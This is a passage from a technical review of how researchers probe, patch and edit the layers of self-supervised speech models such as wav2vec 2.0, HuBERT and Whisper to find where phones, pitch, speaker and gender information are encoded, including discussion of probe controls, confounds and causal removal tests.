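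They also probed a lighter version of the recogniser, which got 15% of words wrong, against 12% for the full model. Its best recurrent layer still gave 37.8% phone accuracy. Phones were thus harder to decode from the full model's recurrent layers, although it recognised words better. Phone accuracy was higher in the full model's convolutional layers, by one and four percentage points.

Probing results depend partly on the probe. Belinkov and Glass got lower accuracy with a linear probe than with one that had a 500-unit hidden layer, though the pattern across layers was similar. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 mainly by canonical correlation analysis (CCA) because they wanted to avoid training classifiers.

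Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how closely two sets of numbers vary together. For example, the two sets might be the 768 numbers of a layer and the 80 bands of a mel spectrogram, measured at the same thousands of moments. CCA forms a weighted sum of each set, choosing the weights that make the correlation between the two sums as high as possible. This correlation is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has as many pairs as there are numbers in the smaller set, here 80.

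The final score is an average of these correlations, with a maximum of 1. Pasad and colleagues weighted each correlation by how much of the representation its direction accounts for. If one direction accounts for 80% of the representation and has a correlation of 1.0, and another accounts for 20% and has a correlation of 0.2, the weighted score is 0.84, compared with 0.6 for a plain average.

CCA also works with labels. The researcher writes each phone as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that phone's position, and CCA finds the weighted sums that best separate the phones, much as a linear probe does. CCA needs no training loop, but it can still overfit. With 768 weights to choose and too few examples, some sums will correlate with the labels by chance. In a follow-up paper, *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) chose the weights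 on one part of the data and computed the correlation on another, and the trends stayed similar.

### The usual layer profile

In wav2vec 2.0, the last convolutional layers and the first Transformer layers correlate most strongly with the mel spectrogram, with scores above 0.75 in the large model. So the convolutional block produces something close to a spectrogram, even though its first-layer filters look little like a mel filter bank.

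Information about phones and words is strongest further up. In the 12-layer model, Pasad and colleagues found the most phone information around layers 6 and 7. To measure it, they sorted phone vectors into 500 clusters and computed how much a vector's cluster reveals about its phone. In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours, phone information peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. Information about word identity was strongest in layers 12 to 18, and similarity to text-based vectors of word meaning peaked between layers 14 and 16.

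In the top layers, the representation becomes more like the convolutional output again. This fits the training task, which requires the network to pick out true content taken from that output. Fine-tuning on transcripts removed this reversal and raised the word information in layers 19 to 24. Pasad and colleagues concluded that the original top layers were a poor starting point for speech recognition. When they reset the top three layers of the 12-layer model to random values before fine-tuning it on ten minutes of transcribed speech, the word error rate fell from 49.0% to 44.1%.

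The 2022 comparison of 11 models linked the shape of the profile to the training task. In models trained to recover the convolutional output, such as wav2vec 2.0, phone and word information peaked in the middle layers and dropped at the top. In HuBERT and WavLM, which predict cluster numbers derived from another model's middle layers, this information stayed high in layers closer to the top. In a randomly initialised network, the information changed little from one Transformer layer to the next, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these profiles.

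Probe performance for pitch and speaker identity tends to peak in lower layers than for phones. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *INSIDESSL*, trained linear probes on every layer of several 12-layer models. Phone accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8 in WavLM and HuBERT. Pitch was most decodable in the early layers, and speaker identity followed a similar pattern. Pitch became gradually less decodable in the later layers of WavLM and HuBERT, but its decodability fell more steeply from about layer 3 in data2vec, which predicts averaged activations from a second copy of itself.

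A layer profile can help an engineer choose a layer. In the 2022 study, Pasad and colleagues ranked the layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT by their CCA score for words and by how well they worked as input for recognising speech and the speaker's intent. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.90. But speech recognisers built on layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 failed to train, even though those layers had high CCA scores for phones, at about 0.6.

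### When the information appears during training

All these profiles describe finished models. To see how a profile develops, researchers can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and probe every layer of each one. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, using six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models that they trained on 831 hours of Dutch. They examined nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax, which differed in the layers where they were strongest and in when they emerged during training. These differences depended partly on how abstract a structure is, meaning how far it is from anything directly measurable in the sound.

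Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, extended this to prosody, the pitch and stress patterns of speech. Infants respond to prosody before they settle on the phones of their language, so one might expect a speech model to acquire prosody first as well. Tanibata and colleagues chose five properties that could separate this explanation from abstractness:

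- F0 in hertz;
- whether F0 is above or below the speaker's own median;
- which syllable of a word carries the stress;
- where one phone ends and the next begins;
- which of 38 phones a frame belongs to.

They trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT from scratch on 960 hours of read English and saved checkpoints from 100 updates onwards, frequently at first and then less often. HuBERT trains in two stages. In the first, a model trains for 250,000 updates to predict clusters of simple spectral features. In the second, a new model starts from random weights and trains for 400,000 updates to predict clusters taken from the first model's sixth layer. They trained a probe with 256 hidden units on each layer of each checkpoint.

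For F0 in hertz, they report R², the share of the variation in F0 that the probe predicts. The other scores are F1, which combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. For phones, they average F1 over the classes, so rare phones count as much as common ones.

| Property | Early score of the best layer | Final score, HuBERT | Final score, wav2vec 2.0 | Best layer at the end (HuBERT / wav2vec 2.0) |
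|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 in hertz | 0.82 by 10,000 updates | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 / 1 |
| Pitch relative to speaker | 0.74 at 100 updates | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7 / 5 |
| Phone boundaries | 0.65–0.68 at 100 updates | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4 / 1 |
| Word stress | 0.58–0.60 at 100 updates | 0.865 | 0.88 | 7 / 8 |
| Phone identity | 0.18 at 100 updates | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9 / 8 |

Scores for phone boundaries were close to their final level almost at once, while scores for phone identity took most of training to develop. Since both properties concern phones, Tanibata and colleagues reject the idea that the network learns prosody as a whole before phones. They conclude that abstractness better explains the order in which properties are learned. A boundary often coincides with an abrupt change in the spectrum, which is easy to detect locally, whereas identifying a phone requires the network to treat different speakers'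 versions of it as the same.

The early scores exaggerate the contrast somewhat. After 100 updates a network has learned very little, so much of what a probe finds there probably comes from the sound itself and the architecture. The boundary score also counted predictions up to one frame off as correct. If phones last about four frames, boundaries placed blindly every four frames would often be counted as correct. Guessing among 38 phones succeeds far less often, so phone identity had much more room to improve. Tanibata and colleagues acknowledge this difference and the lack of a comparison model trained on other kinds of sound. De Heer Kloots and colleagues included one, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech recordings.

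The clearest result comes from HuBERT, where the best layer for phone identity was layer 5 at the end of the first training stage and layer 9 after the same number of updates in the second. The two models had the same architecture and type of task, and differed only in the clusters they had to predict, so the new targets seem to have caused the shift to a later layer.

A shift in the best layer is weak evidence by itself, because at the end of the first stage the best layer led by less than 0.002. Averages over groups of layers are steadier. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the mean score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12 but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3. A linear probe gave the same best layers and an even larger rise in layers 10 to 12, from 0.56 to 0.72, so the nonlinear probe's hidden layer didn't cause the shift. In wav2vec 2.0, whose targets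 don't switch, the best layer settled at 7 or 8 by about 20,000 updates. Tanibata and colleagues trained each model only once, and another random start could change exactly which layers score best.

By the end of training, probes decoded pitch in hertz (F0) much less well from HuBERT's middle layers than from layer 1, with a low of about 0.69 at layer 8. They decoded pitch relative to the speaker best from layer 7. To predict relative pitch, a probe needs some information about the speaker's usual range. A single 20 ms stretch of sound doesn't provide that information, but higher layers can gather it from the rest of the utterance.

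The stress results rest on much less data than the others, 600 segments from ten speakers, or 4.6 minutes of speech.

### Why the best layer differs between studies

The studies agree that phones are usually most decodable above the first few layers, but they name different layers:

| Model | Transformer layers | Best layer for phones | Measure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, small | 12 | 6–7 | clusters of phone vectors | Pasad and colleagues |
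| wav2vec 2.0, small | 12 | 8 | non-linear probe on frames | Tanibata and colleagues |
| HuBERT, small | 12 | 7–8 | linear probe | Sadok and Alameda-Pineda |
| HuBERT, small | 12 | 9 | non-linear probe on frames | Tanibata and colleagues |
| data2vec, small | 12 | 4 | linear probe | Sadok and Alameda-Pineda |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 24 | 11 and 18–19 | clusters of phone vectors | Pasad and colleagues |

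Language models that take in audio without a separate speech encoder differ even more. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) found that phones were most decodable at layer 11 of 48 in one such model, Gemma 4 12B. The score there was 0.646 over 57 classes, against 0.003 for always choosing the most common phone. The choice of layer may hardly matter in Whisper. *VocSim* (2025), a benchmark that compares audio vectors without training a probe, tested all 32 encoder layers of a large Whisper model on 19 sets of sounds and found only small differences between layers.

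Some of the disagreement arises because scores differ little between layers. In the Tanibata study, all 12 layers scored between about 0.80 and 0.86 for speaker-relative pitch, so the exact position of the peak means little. Scores from different studies also aren't comparable, because the studies use between 38 and 67 phone classes and take their labels from hand-marked recordings, forced aligners or, in Sadok and Alameda-Pineda's case, other neural networks.

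The pooling method matters because neighbouring frames contain different information. Pasad and colleagues averaged only the middle third of each phone, to reduce the influence of adjacent sounds. Mojarad and Tang averaged the whole consonant or cluster, and Tanibata and colleagues classified single frames, including those at the edges. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (2024) compares ways of pooling a word's frames in the large HuBERT model. Averaging across the word retained more of its meaning, and using only the middle frame retained more of its identity. The choice of pooling method could therefore change the profile found in a study of words.

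The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. The same 2024 paper finds that words that sound alike have much more similar vectors than words with similar meanings in every layer. It also finds that the same layers are best for both sound and meaning, whereas Pasad and colleagues had found meaning concentrated in a narrower range of layers than word identity. Both findings can be true because similarity between whole vectors depends on all 768 or 1,024 numbers, and sound may account for most of the variation in them. CCA can pick out a few directions related to meaning and ignore the rest.

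Different probes can also give different results for the same layer. In *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on each layer of several models, for tasks such as recognising emotion and accent. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a recording the most common label among the recordings with the closest vectors. It learns no weights, so it works well only if the property accounts for much of the distance between vectors. It could miss a property stored in a few numbers out of hundreds, even if the neural network could detect that property easily.

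To compare training checkpoints on labelled categories such as phones, de Heer Kloots and colleagues used a silhouette score, which measures how much closer each example is to its own class than to the nearest other class. They avoided classification accuracy because earlier work had found it less sensitive to small changes during training. Accuracy can stop rising once the classes no longer overlap, but the silhouette score keeps rising as they move further apart.

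A drop in scores in the upper layers does not necessarily mean that information has been lost. Pasad and colleagues point out that a Transformer can move information between frames, so a vowel's identity may become harder to find in its own frames while remaining available elsewhere in the utterance. Scores also depend on whether the input is masked. The last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 gave unusual scores when the model received complete recordings. When the researchers hid parts of the input, as in training, and examined only the hidden stretches, phone and word information increased in those two layers and decreased in the others. The low scores at the top of wav2vec 2.0 therefore show only that phones are hard to decode from their own frames in unmasked speech.

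## Controls for probes and tests of whether the model uses the information

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network under study. Controls rule out many of these reasons, but finding out whether the model uses a decodable factor requires a separate test.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe with enough learned weights can memorise which label goes with which input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this and tested it on ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a written sentence into a vector. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "the" might always be tagged as a plural noun. These tags follow no rule,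 so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

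The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task, but it memorised far more random tags, so its good score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the usual way of restraining a probe, but it did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily read word identity from the first layer and use it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

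Applying this design to speech by giving each phone one random label makes a poor control. English has only about 40 phones, and a good speech representation already separates them. Suppose the real task is voicing, and the control assigns "A" to [p], [d] and [m] and "B" to [b], [t] and [n]. A probe that can tell the phones apart will learn this split too. In 768 dimensions, a linear probe can separate any 769 points in general position however they are labelled, so it can fit random labels for 40 phone averages. If the real task is phone identity and each phone gets its own random label, the control is the same task with the names swapped, and every probe has a selectivity of about zero. High control accuracy would then reflect how well the representation encodes phones, which is what the researcher wanted to measure.

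*Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered a similar problem with text. Its probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces this contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. A representation can contain such information if the labels depend on something it encodes.

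A better control tests for the specific shortcut that a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predict whether a hidden state, copied into another run of the model, will lead to the right answer. States from early positions lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases.

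Both ideas would suit the consonant-cluster study by Mojarad and Tang, whose probe for /nt/ and /nd/ may have been recognising whole words. Giving each word a random label would test this. If the probe separated these arbitrary groups of words just as well, it could have succeeded with /nt/ and /nd/ without any information about the missing consonant. For their other task, deciding whether a cluster was reduced, they could shuffle the labels among tokens of the same word.

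Frame-level labels need a further precaution because neighbouring frames usually share a label. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole label sequences between inputs, which keeps the order within each sequence. On its three artificial tasks, control probes stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy achievable from position alone, while the real probes reached 94% to 100%. With speech, one could give each recording the phone labels of another recording of similar length.

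Another approach is to measure how difficult it is for a probe to extract the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representation. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated set of weights requires more bits than one that learns a simple rule, even if both are equally accurate.

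### When the input would have been enough

Phones differ in their spectra, so a probe can classify many of them from a spectrogram alone. A network with random weights also passes on much of this information. A study of what training adds therefore needs to compare probes on the trained network with probes on the spectrogram and on a network with random weights.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, studied three networks: a Transformer speech recogniser, a recurrent recogniser, and a recurrent network that matches images with spoken captions. They probed the spectral input features and every layer, in both the trained network and a randomly initialised copy. They scored each probe by the share of errors it removed compared with always guessing the most common phone. By that measure, the best recurrent layer in Belinkov and Glass's study removed about 29%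 of the errors, with 33.7% accuracy against 7.25% for guessing.

In the Transformer, probes on single frames scored much higher after training than before. In the recurrent networks, the trained and untrained scores were closer, and the untrained scores rose in the higher layers. That rise probably comes from the architecture, though a researcher who probed only the trained network could have attributed it to learning. Each recurrent layer mixes the current features with those of the previous time step, so even random weights supply new combinations of features and some context, which a linear probe can use. An untrained Transformer mixes all the time steps at once, and its scores stayed flat from layer to layer.

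Chrupała and colleagues also averaged all the frames of an utterance and trained a probe to predict which phones occurred in it. In this test, training the network made a large difference for recurrent networks as well. They recommend using such pooled tests alongside tests on single frames, but part of the difference comes from the averaging, because the activations in the untrained recurrent networks averaged out to nearly zero and left the probe with little information.

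Training may have changed a network's representations even if a probe is just as accurate on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the ELMo layer, so the probe seems to have relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

### When a label stands for something else

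Suppose that all the women in a corpus have an average pitch (F0) above 170 Hz and all the men have one below 155 Hz. A probe for gender could then score 100% by comparing pitch with a threshold of 160 Hz, even if the representation contained nothing else about gender. Testing the probe on men and women with the same average pitch would reveal this, whereas testing it on more recordings of the same kind would not. Another test is to lower the pitch of a woman's recording to 120 Hz without changing her formants. If the probe then classifies the speaker as a man, it depends on pitch.

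Speaker labels have a similar weakness. In a corpus of audiobooks, each volunteer may have read into one microphone in one room. The hum of the room and the frequency response of the microphone then identify the speaker as reliably as the voice does. A fair test trains the probe on recordings from one set of equipment and tests it on recordings of the same people from another. A simpler check is to run the probe on pauses alone. If it can still identify the speaker, it is using the sound of the room or the microphone. The researcher has to cut the pauses out before running the encoder, because otherwise their frames may carry information from the speech around them.

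When a confound is labelled, regression can remove it. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) addresses the risk that a word probe may only be detecting phones. It uses linear regression to predict each frame's HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0 vector from the frame's phone, subtracts the prediction, and trains the word probe on what is left. It then repeats the test with pairs and triples of neighbouring phones, which removes more of the word's sound each time. The regression is fitted without sequences that contain a whole word, because subtracting those would also remove the word.

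Chrupała and colleagues faced another confound in the network trained on images and captions. Captions of similar pictures tend to use the same words, and so the same phones. Similar activations for two captions might therefore reflect similar pictures. They first predicted how alike two phone sequences were from the similarity of the pictures alone, then added the similarity of the activations. The coefficient of partial determination is the share of the remaining error that this addition removes:

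partial R² = (error with pictures − error with pictures and activations) / error with pictures

If the error falls from 100 to 80, partial R² is 0.2. In the upper recurrent layers, the activations still improved the prediction substantially, so the pictures could not explain the whole relationship.

### Gender in Whisper

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, probed a large version of Whisper with 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. To predict the speaker's gender, they averaged the encoder's frames over time and trained a linear probe for each layer on 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings. On 500 test recordings, accuracy rose from 55.5% at layer 0, close to chance, to 94.6% at layer 25.

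A linear probe can read the speaker's gender from layer 25 of Whisper's encoder with 94.6% accuracy, but the information was already in layer 0, in a form that the linear probe could not read. Everything in layer 25 is computed from layer 0, so a classifier that takes layer 0, runs Whisper's next 25 layers on it and then applies the successful probe also gets 94.6%.

Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let G be the speaker's gender, and H₀ and H₂₅ the complete sequences of frames at the two layers. The mutual information I(G; H) is the average reduction in uncertainty about G, in bits, that comes from knowing H. Since the network computes H₂₅ from H₀ without any other source of information about G,

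I(G; H₂₅) ≤ I(G; H₀)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the same argument to BERT, a language model for text, and concluded that its vectors contain no more information about syntax than the sentence itself. The rise from 55.5% to 94.6% therefore measures how much easier the information became to read out with a weighted sum, not how much information the network added.

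The inequality applies to the complete sequence, but the probe received only an average, which can gain information with depth even though the full sequence cannot. For example, one number in layer 0 might alternate between +1 and −1 for men and between +3 and −3 for women. Its average is 0 for both, so the averaged vector does not distinguish them. If a later layer removes the minus signs, the averages become 1 and 3, and a linear probe can separate them.

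A single frame can also gain information from other frames. In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) found that after layer 0 of the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the first and last frames of a recording predicted gender at least as well as the frames in between, even though the first and last frames often contain only silence. In the last four layers of the versions fine-tuned for speech recognition, the middle frames were close to chance, while the first and last frames still encoded gender. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the networks reuse these positions as storage. A probe on the averaged frames would not have shown this, because its accuracy was similar from layer 10 to layer 21.

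Glazer and colleagues also report that accuracy in distinguishing clean recordings from noisy or otherwise difficult ones rose from 58.4% at layer 0 to 90.0% at layer 27. Their accent results are harder to interpret because the main text gives 97.0% for four accents at layer 22, whereas the appendix lists 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Accuracy is unlikely to rise 18 points and then fall by almost 15 within five layers, so the numbers may come from different test sets.

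To probe for meaning, they synthesised single words from categories such as fruit, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. In the last encoder layer, accuracy averaged 85.6% and was highest for countries, at 91.2%. They conclude that the encoder represents meaning. But many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", so a probe could also identify them by sound. Comparing the scores with those from a spectrogram, or from invented words with the same endings, would help to separate the two explanations.

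Decodable information may also have no visible effect on the output. Whisper sometimes transcribes noise or music as fluent sentences. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 non-speech clips, focusing on those that produced such text, and 400 speech clips. A linear probe on the final token's decoder activations separated the two sets perfectly in layers 10 to 28, yet Whisper had written the false sentences. However, the decoder had already produced the text by that point, so the probe may have picked up differences between the two kinds of transcript.

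### Changing Whisper's activations

To test what affects the transcript, Glazer and colleagues intervened on parts of the network. In component patching, they run the model on one recording and save the activations of a chosen part, such as the attention block of one layer. They then run it on the recording of interest and mix in the saved values:

new activation = (1 − α) × original + α × saved

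With α = 1, the saved values completely replace the original ones, and the rest of the network then runs as usual. Ablation sets the part's activations to zero.

To study errors caused by context, researchers synthesised 700 sentences in which an unlikely word replaces a likely one that sounds similar, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 of them. The researchers then patched activations from white noise into the encoder and decoder, one component at a time. In 136 of the 153 cases, this made the transcript contain the word the voice had spoken. Patching the encoder worked in 130 cases and patching the decoder in 126, so patching either one alone could correct at least 120 sentences.

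The result is surprising if the encoder only processes sound, since noise should then make its output worse. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder also carries expectations from context, and that these can override the sound. The experiment shows that activations inside the encoder affect which word Whisper writes. However, white noise disturbs everything a component computes, so the effect cannot be attributed to context alone. The network is also large, with many components to try for each sentence, and patching some of them may change an uncertain word by accident. Applying the same patches to sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly would show how often they introduce errors.

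A second experiment examined repetition, in which Whisper writes the same phrase over and over. On 102 recordings that tend to trigger this, the researchers intervened on three parts of each decoder layer: the self-attention, which draws on the text so far, the cross-attention, which draws on the encoder's output, and the feed-forward block. They replaced a part's activations with those from clean speech or set them to zero. Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Within layer 18, intervening on one of its 20 parallel attention heads reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changes to self-attention and the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect.

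This comes closer to identifying a mechanism than the white-noise test, because a few parts of the decoder made a large difference and most made none. It also needs no probe. Whether an engineer could leave the change in place depends on how it affects ordinary recordings.

Glazer and colleagues also skipped the encoder's top layers, applying its final normalisation to an earlier layer's output and passing the result to the decoder. Layers up to about 22 gave mostly empty or fragmentary text. At layer 26, a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose" was transcribed as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Around layer 30, roughly 60% of the samples ended in repetition, and only the last two layers gave correct transcripts. The decoder was trained only on the final layer's output, so the words may be present at layer 25 even though the decoder fails to transcribe them. It may also produce phrases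 from its training data. In Qwen2-Audio, which joins a Whisper encoder to a text language model, "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language.

None of these experiments changes the gender information, so they don't show whether Whisper uses it. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) found that the better a probe could extract gender from Whisper, the lower the error rate for women was relative to men. This correlation hints that Whisper uses gender, but probe performance and the error gap could both depend on something else, such as the quality of the recordings.

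### Removing a factor

If a model uses a factor, removing it should make the output worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the test, called amnesic probing, in four steps:

1. Check with a probe that the model encodes the factor.
2. Remove the factor and measure how much worse the model does its own task.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and compare the damage.
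4. Add the factor back explicitly and check that performance recovers.

The third step matters because almost any edit disturbs a network a little.

Krishnan and colleagues applied this idea to gender in speech recognisers, using a removal method called LEACE. For two groups, LEACE changes the vectors just enough to make the groups' averages coincide. Once they do, no linear classifier can separate the groups better than guessing on the data used to fit the method. The edited vector is

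f(**x**) = **x** − **W**⁺**PW**(**x** − **m**)

Here **m** is the average of all the vectors. **W** rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, **P** keeps only the part that varies with gender, and **W**⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the resulting gender component from **x**.

They removed gender information from the output of the first Transformer layer, passed the edited frames to the next layer, and repeated this up to the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the input to every later layer. After the last edit, the recogniser produced its transcript as usual.

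| Recogniser | Test set | Words wrong before | Words wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |
| HuBERT | LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight in most cases. It is close to zero for wav2vec 2.0, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech. HuBERT might use gender, perhaps to adjust for differences between voices, or the edits might have damaged other information. The paper reports no comparison with random edits, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

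The small change in wav2vec 2.0 does not prove that it makes no use of gender information either. In the early layers, linear probes failed right after each edit, but gender could still be read with a non-linear probe, and after the next layer it was almost fully readable with linear probes again. Those layers could therefore have used it throughout. Only the last two layers failed to recover it. Their output goes into a single linear layer that selects the letters, so linear removal there is enough to keep that layer from using gender. The table supports the narrow claim that wav2vec 2.0 hardly needs linearly readable gender information in its final output to select the right letters.

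Removal can fail in less obvious ways. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) treats a factor as occupying a subspace, a small set of directions, and checks that subspace with four measurements. Retention is how well a probe finds the factor inside the subspace, and leakage is how well a new probe finds it in everything outside. Purity is how poorly a probe finds a second factor inside the subspace. Interference is the error rate for that second factor after removal.

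In BERT, removing the directions that an ordinary logistic regression probe used for gender gave excellent retention but high leakage. Another probe could still find gender afterward, because BERT stores it redundantly. Deleting the direction a probe happened to find is therefore a weak test of whether the model uses the information, as *Refit the Probe* notes in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". LEACE did much better in BERT. In HuBERT, though, it leaked when Naowarat and colleagues fitted it on one part of the data and tested it on another, because its guarantee covers only the data it was fitted on.

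A compact subspace of HuBERT's representations captured phones and contained little about the speaker. None of the methods tried could confine speaker information to such a subspace once the test included new voices, although that information did stay separate from the phones. An experimenter can therefore remove phone information from HuBERT fairly cleanly, but a method fitted to remove speaker identity for one group of people may leave much of it in place for others.

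### Predicting the representation from known features

Scores from speaker probes and phone probes are hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) decoded the speaker from the small wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with every class counting equally. The higher score does not mean that the speaker shapes the representation more, because a factor may occupy only a few of the 768 dimensions and still be easy to decode.

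Shen and colleagues reversed the direction with what they call an encoding probe. It takes known features of a frame as input and predicts the frame's activation vector. They used ridge regression, which chooses a weight matrix **B** and an offset **c** to minimise

Σ ‖**h** − (**By** + **c**)‖² + α‖**B**‖²

where **h** is the activation vector, **y** the list of features, and the sum runs over the training frames. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the solution stable when features overlap. Unexplained variance is the squared error on test frames divided by the total variation in those frames. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 1 if the features are useless.

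The features came in five sets:

- acoustics, with 25 measurements such as pitch, loudness and formants;
- phonetics, the probability of each phone at that moment;
- the speaker's identity;
- syntax, such as a word's part of speech and its place in the sentence;
- lexicon, a vector of 100 numbers for the word, taken from a text model.

The speech data were about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of LibriSpeech. Shen and colleagues measured a set's contribution by removing the set, refitting the regression and recording how much the unexplained variance rose. They compared the original wav2vec 2.0 with a version fine-tuned for speech recognition and another that they fine-tuned to identify speakers.

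In every layer of the original model and the recogniser, removing acoustics or phonetics from the regression reduced the variation it explained more than removing the speaker labels did. The speaker labels contributed even less in the recogniser than in the original model. In the version trained to identify speakers, removing acoustics or phonetics hardly mattered from about layer 7 upwards, but without the speaker labels the regression explained almost nothing. A probe could still decode phones from the top layers of this version with above-chance accuracy, but decoding alone would not have shown that phones accounted for a negligible share of the variation.

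The regression can also partly separate the contributions of correlated features. Suppose the full feature set leaves 50% of the variance unexplained. Removing pitch raises this to 51%, removing speaker identity raises it to 52%, and removing both raises it to 65%. The last increase is 15 points, 12 more than the first two combined. Either feature can supply the information behind those 12 points, since a speaker's identity largely determines their average pitch. Shen and colleagues therefore removed feature sets in pairs as well as singly. In a second case study, they found that syntax contributed even when the regression already included the lexicon, so correlations with word identity could not fully explain this contribution.

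Removing a feature set also reduces the number of inputs, so they repeated the test by shuffling each set across frames, and the curves barely changed. Larger sets do have an advantage. When they compressed the 100 lexical numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the lexical set kept only about 57% of its contribution. Comparing one feature across models is therefore safer than ranking different features within a model. The speaker's low ranking in the original wav2vec 2.0 is less open to this objection, because the speaker labels filled about 250 columns and still contributed less than the 25 acoustic measurements did.

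The speaker labels are also ambiguous because the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. The labels can therefore account for anything constant across a person's recordings, including the microphone. A different speaker-identification model, fine-tuned on another corpus, also looked much like the original wav2vec 2.0, so the strong speaker effect depends on the training or test data as well as the task.

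A large contribution to the variance also does not show that the model uses a feature, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A factor's effect on the output depends on the weight the next layer gives it, so a factor that explains 1% of the variance can decide the output, and one that explains half can have no effect.

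## Finding and naming factors with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from the activations, without the labelled factor that a probe needs. Naming those directions is a separate step.

### Why one unit responds to several sounds

Each number in an activation vector is called a unit or neuron. A single unit may respond to sirens, laughter and the vowel of "tea", which makes it hard to match units to factors. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) calls this polysemanticity and gives the usual explanation, superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the activation space rather than its own unit.

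Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three sounds. It could place their directions 120 degrees apart:

- laughter: (1, 0)
- siren: (−0.5, 0.87)
- birdsong: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each unit now responds to more than one sound. The first unit rises for laughter and falls by the same amount for a siren or birdsong, so its output alone doesn't distinguish a siren from birdsong. If all three sounds occur together at equal strength, the directions cancel and the layer outputs (0, 0), just as it does for silence. Superposition therefore works only if few factors are present at once.

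### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

The autoencoder turns an activation vector **x** into a longer vector **z**, then rebuilds **x** from it:

**z** = σ(**W**ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = **W**_d**z** + **b**_d

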